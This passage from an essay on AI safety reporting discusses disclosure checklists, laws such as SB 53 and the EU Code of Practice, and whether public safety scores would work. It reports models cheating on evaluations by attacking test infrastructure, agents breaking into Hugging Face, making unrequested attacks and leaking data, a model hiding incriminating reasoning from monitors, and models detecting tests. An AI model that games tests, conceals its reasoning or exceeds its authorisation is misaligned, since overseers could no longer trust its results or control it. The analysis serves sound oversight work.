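The first and last headings add the most to the specimen. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 61% on a virology test and concludes that the model is below the level of concern. If the developer never stated what score would have raised concern, it could have drawn the same conclusion at 81%. STREAM asks developers to state that score and say whether they committed to it in advance.

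McCaslin and colleagues also describe a change that readers could easily miss. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. This may have improved the test, but a low score on a test of dangerous capability is reassuring, so a harder test can make a model look safer to anyone who compares the result with older ones.

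STREAM covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test, so a developer could satisfy most of the checklist by describing a test of ten trivial questions in full detail. If some details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

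Vishwarupe and colleagues have proposed a stricter rule for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It would apply when authors use results to argue that an advanced general-purpose model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. Authors would list every such claim with its scope and the material someone would need to check it. If the coding agent were such a model, the rule would cover the claim that it is "safe for unsupervised use" but not the description "harmful conduct in 4.4% of runs".

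By default, authors publish enough material for anyone to repeat the test. If publishing it would help attackers, a confidential panel examines it instead. If that is also impossible, authors may mention the result but can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

Making the strength of a safety claim depend on how much others can check is a sensible answer to the objection that safety tests are too sensitive to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. Two outside organisations evaluated it, yet key parts of the risk report remained redacted and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety results.

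The weakness is that nobody has to submit a system card to a conference, so a company could leave the claim out of its paper and put it on the launch page. Vishwarupe and colleagues would reply that system cards cite NeurIPS research and that governments use peer-reviewed work when they write standards, so a higher standard at NeurIPS would spread. That might happen, but it would be slow.

### What the laws require

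Laws do reach the developers themselves, but they ask for assessments and leave the choice of scores to the company.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved when they release such a model. The law doesn't prescribe a benchmark or scale, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so inventing a result would be illegal.

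In SB 53, "catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. An agent that fakes tests in 3% of runs, or leaks a customer list, does far less harm than that. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without publishing any of the safety figures in the specimen.

New York's RAISE Act likewise makes large developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require a score.

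The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, with evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The regulator may therefore see something much like the specimen's safety entries while customers see very little. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the AI Act requires evaluation by "standardised protocols", but they also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that outside assessments were limited and not standardised.

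Legislators have a good reason not to write a benchmark or a pass mark into law. Scores can rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3, so such a law could be out of date before it took effect. But when the law names neither, two companies can both obey it and publish results that nobody can compare. A law could avoid much of this problem by letting developers choose their tests and requiring them to report the number of runs, the failures and the safeguards in place for each test they rely on.

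### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI later wrote that the delay gave it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about a week after Anthropic and Google released new flagship models.

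This is how a minimum safety bar should work, since no gain in performance made up for the model's failure to meet it. It was also a sacrifice, because OpenAI went nearly two months without a new flagship in a very competitive market. But the explanation gave no failure rate and no limit, so customers of GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, cannot tell whether it meets the same bar.

OpenAI's words fit either of two cases, illustrated here with invented figures. In the first, GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority in 6% of test runs and GPT-6 in 3%, and OpenAI's limit was 5%, so the existing model was fine and the update was worse. In the second, both models did so in 3% of runs, but OpenAI had lowered its limit to 2%, so customers were using a model that OpenAI would no longer release.

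Unlike a bare number, the words still identified the fault, so a company using any Astra model knew to check whether the model stayed within its permissions. A rate from an internal test that outsiders had never seen would have added little unless OpenAI also described the test.

### Would a public score make models safer?

fargento's argument for publishing a safety score is that companies will compete on it. They certainly compete on capability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, a ranking that both companies cite.

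There is also some evidence that developers can quickly improve what they measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation in which a model faces an extremely hard hacking problem and can cheat by attacking the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated this way in 48.2% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this evaluation, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. But the pressure to improve came from an embarrassing incident, so the result doesn't show that a public ranking would have the same effect.

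Competition has also worked against safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, and that some cite their competitors. Supporters of a public score can reply that this is to be expected when customers can see which model is most capable but not which is safest.

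The most serious objection is that companies will game the score. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The cars' software detected the test and cut emissions only during it. An AI developer could get a similar result unintentionally if training rewards good behaviour in tests and the model learns to detect them.

Gaming does more harm to a safety score than to a performance score, because buyers take much longer to notice. Suppose a vendor advertises an agent as fixing 72% of bugs and leaking records in 0.04% of runs, but the true figures are 50% and 0.4%. After 100 bugs, the buyer has about 50 fixes instead of 72 and knows something is wrong. After 300 runs, there is still a 30% chance that the buyer has seen no leak. Even one leak would prove little, since an agent with the advertised rate would produce at least one in 300 runs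 about 11% of the time.

OpenAI's figures show how a score could improve while the fault remains. In its simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about half as many serious misconduct flags as Sol. OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from better concealment, and the flag count alone can't distinguish this from better behaviour. Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests that included instructions to do so, and the failures in the hacking evaluation were attacks on infrastructure, which are harder to hide.

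A result can give false assurance even if nobody has gamed the test. On the launch page, OpenAI used the 0% in the hacking evaluation as evidence that Astra is its "most aligned model". Six days later, it expanded the system card's discussion of limits to explain that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, AISI published the test in which Astra made unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs. The 0% was accurate for the narrow hacking evaluation, but a customer who took it as a general safety score would have been badly misled.

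A required score can also lead companies to do only enough to meet it. If a law capped the fault rate on a named test at 5%, a company at 4.9% would have little reason to improve further, and it might move its safety staff from faults the test misses to the one it counts. Supporters could answer that if companies had to publish the rate itself, and not just whether they passed, 2% would still look better than 4.9%.

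The best reply to the objection about gaming also comes from the Volkswagen case. Independent researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road, and their results contradicted the official figures. If no figures had been published, high emissions would have been disappointing but would not have proved a claim false. Similarly, a stated rate on a stated task is much easier to refute than a vague assurance that a model is safe.

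That reply is convincing only if outsiders run the second test. They need access to the model, money that doesn't depend on the result, and tasks that the developer hasn't seen. Private tasks would stop a company from training on the answers, but a model might still recognise that it was being tested, so the outside check also has to include a sample of real use, as the road tests did.
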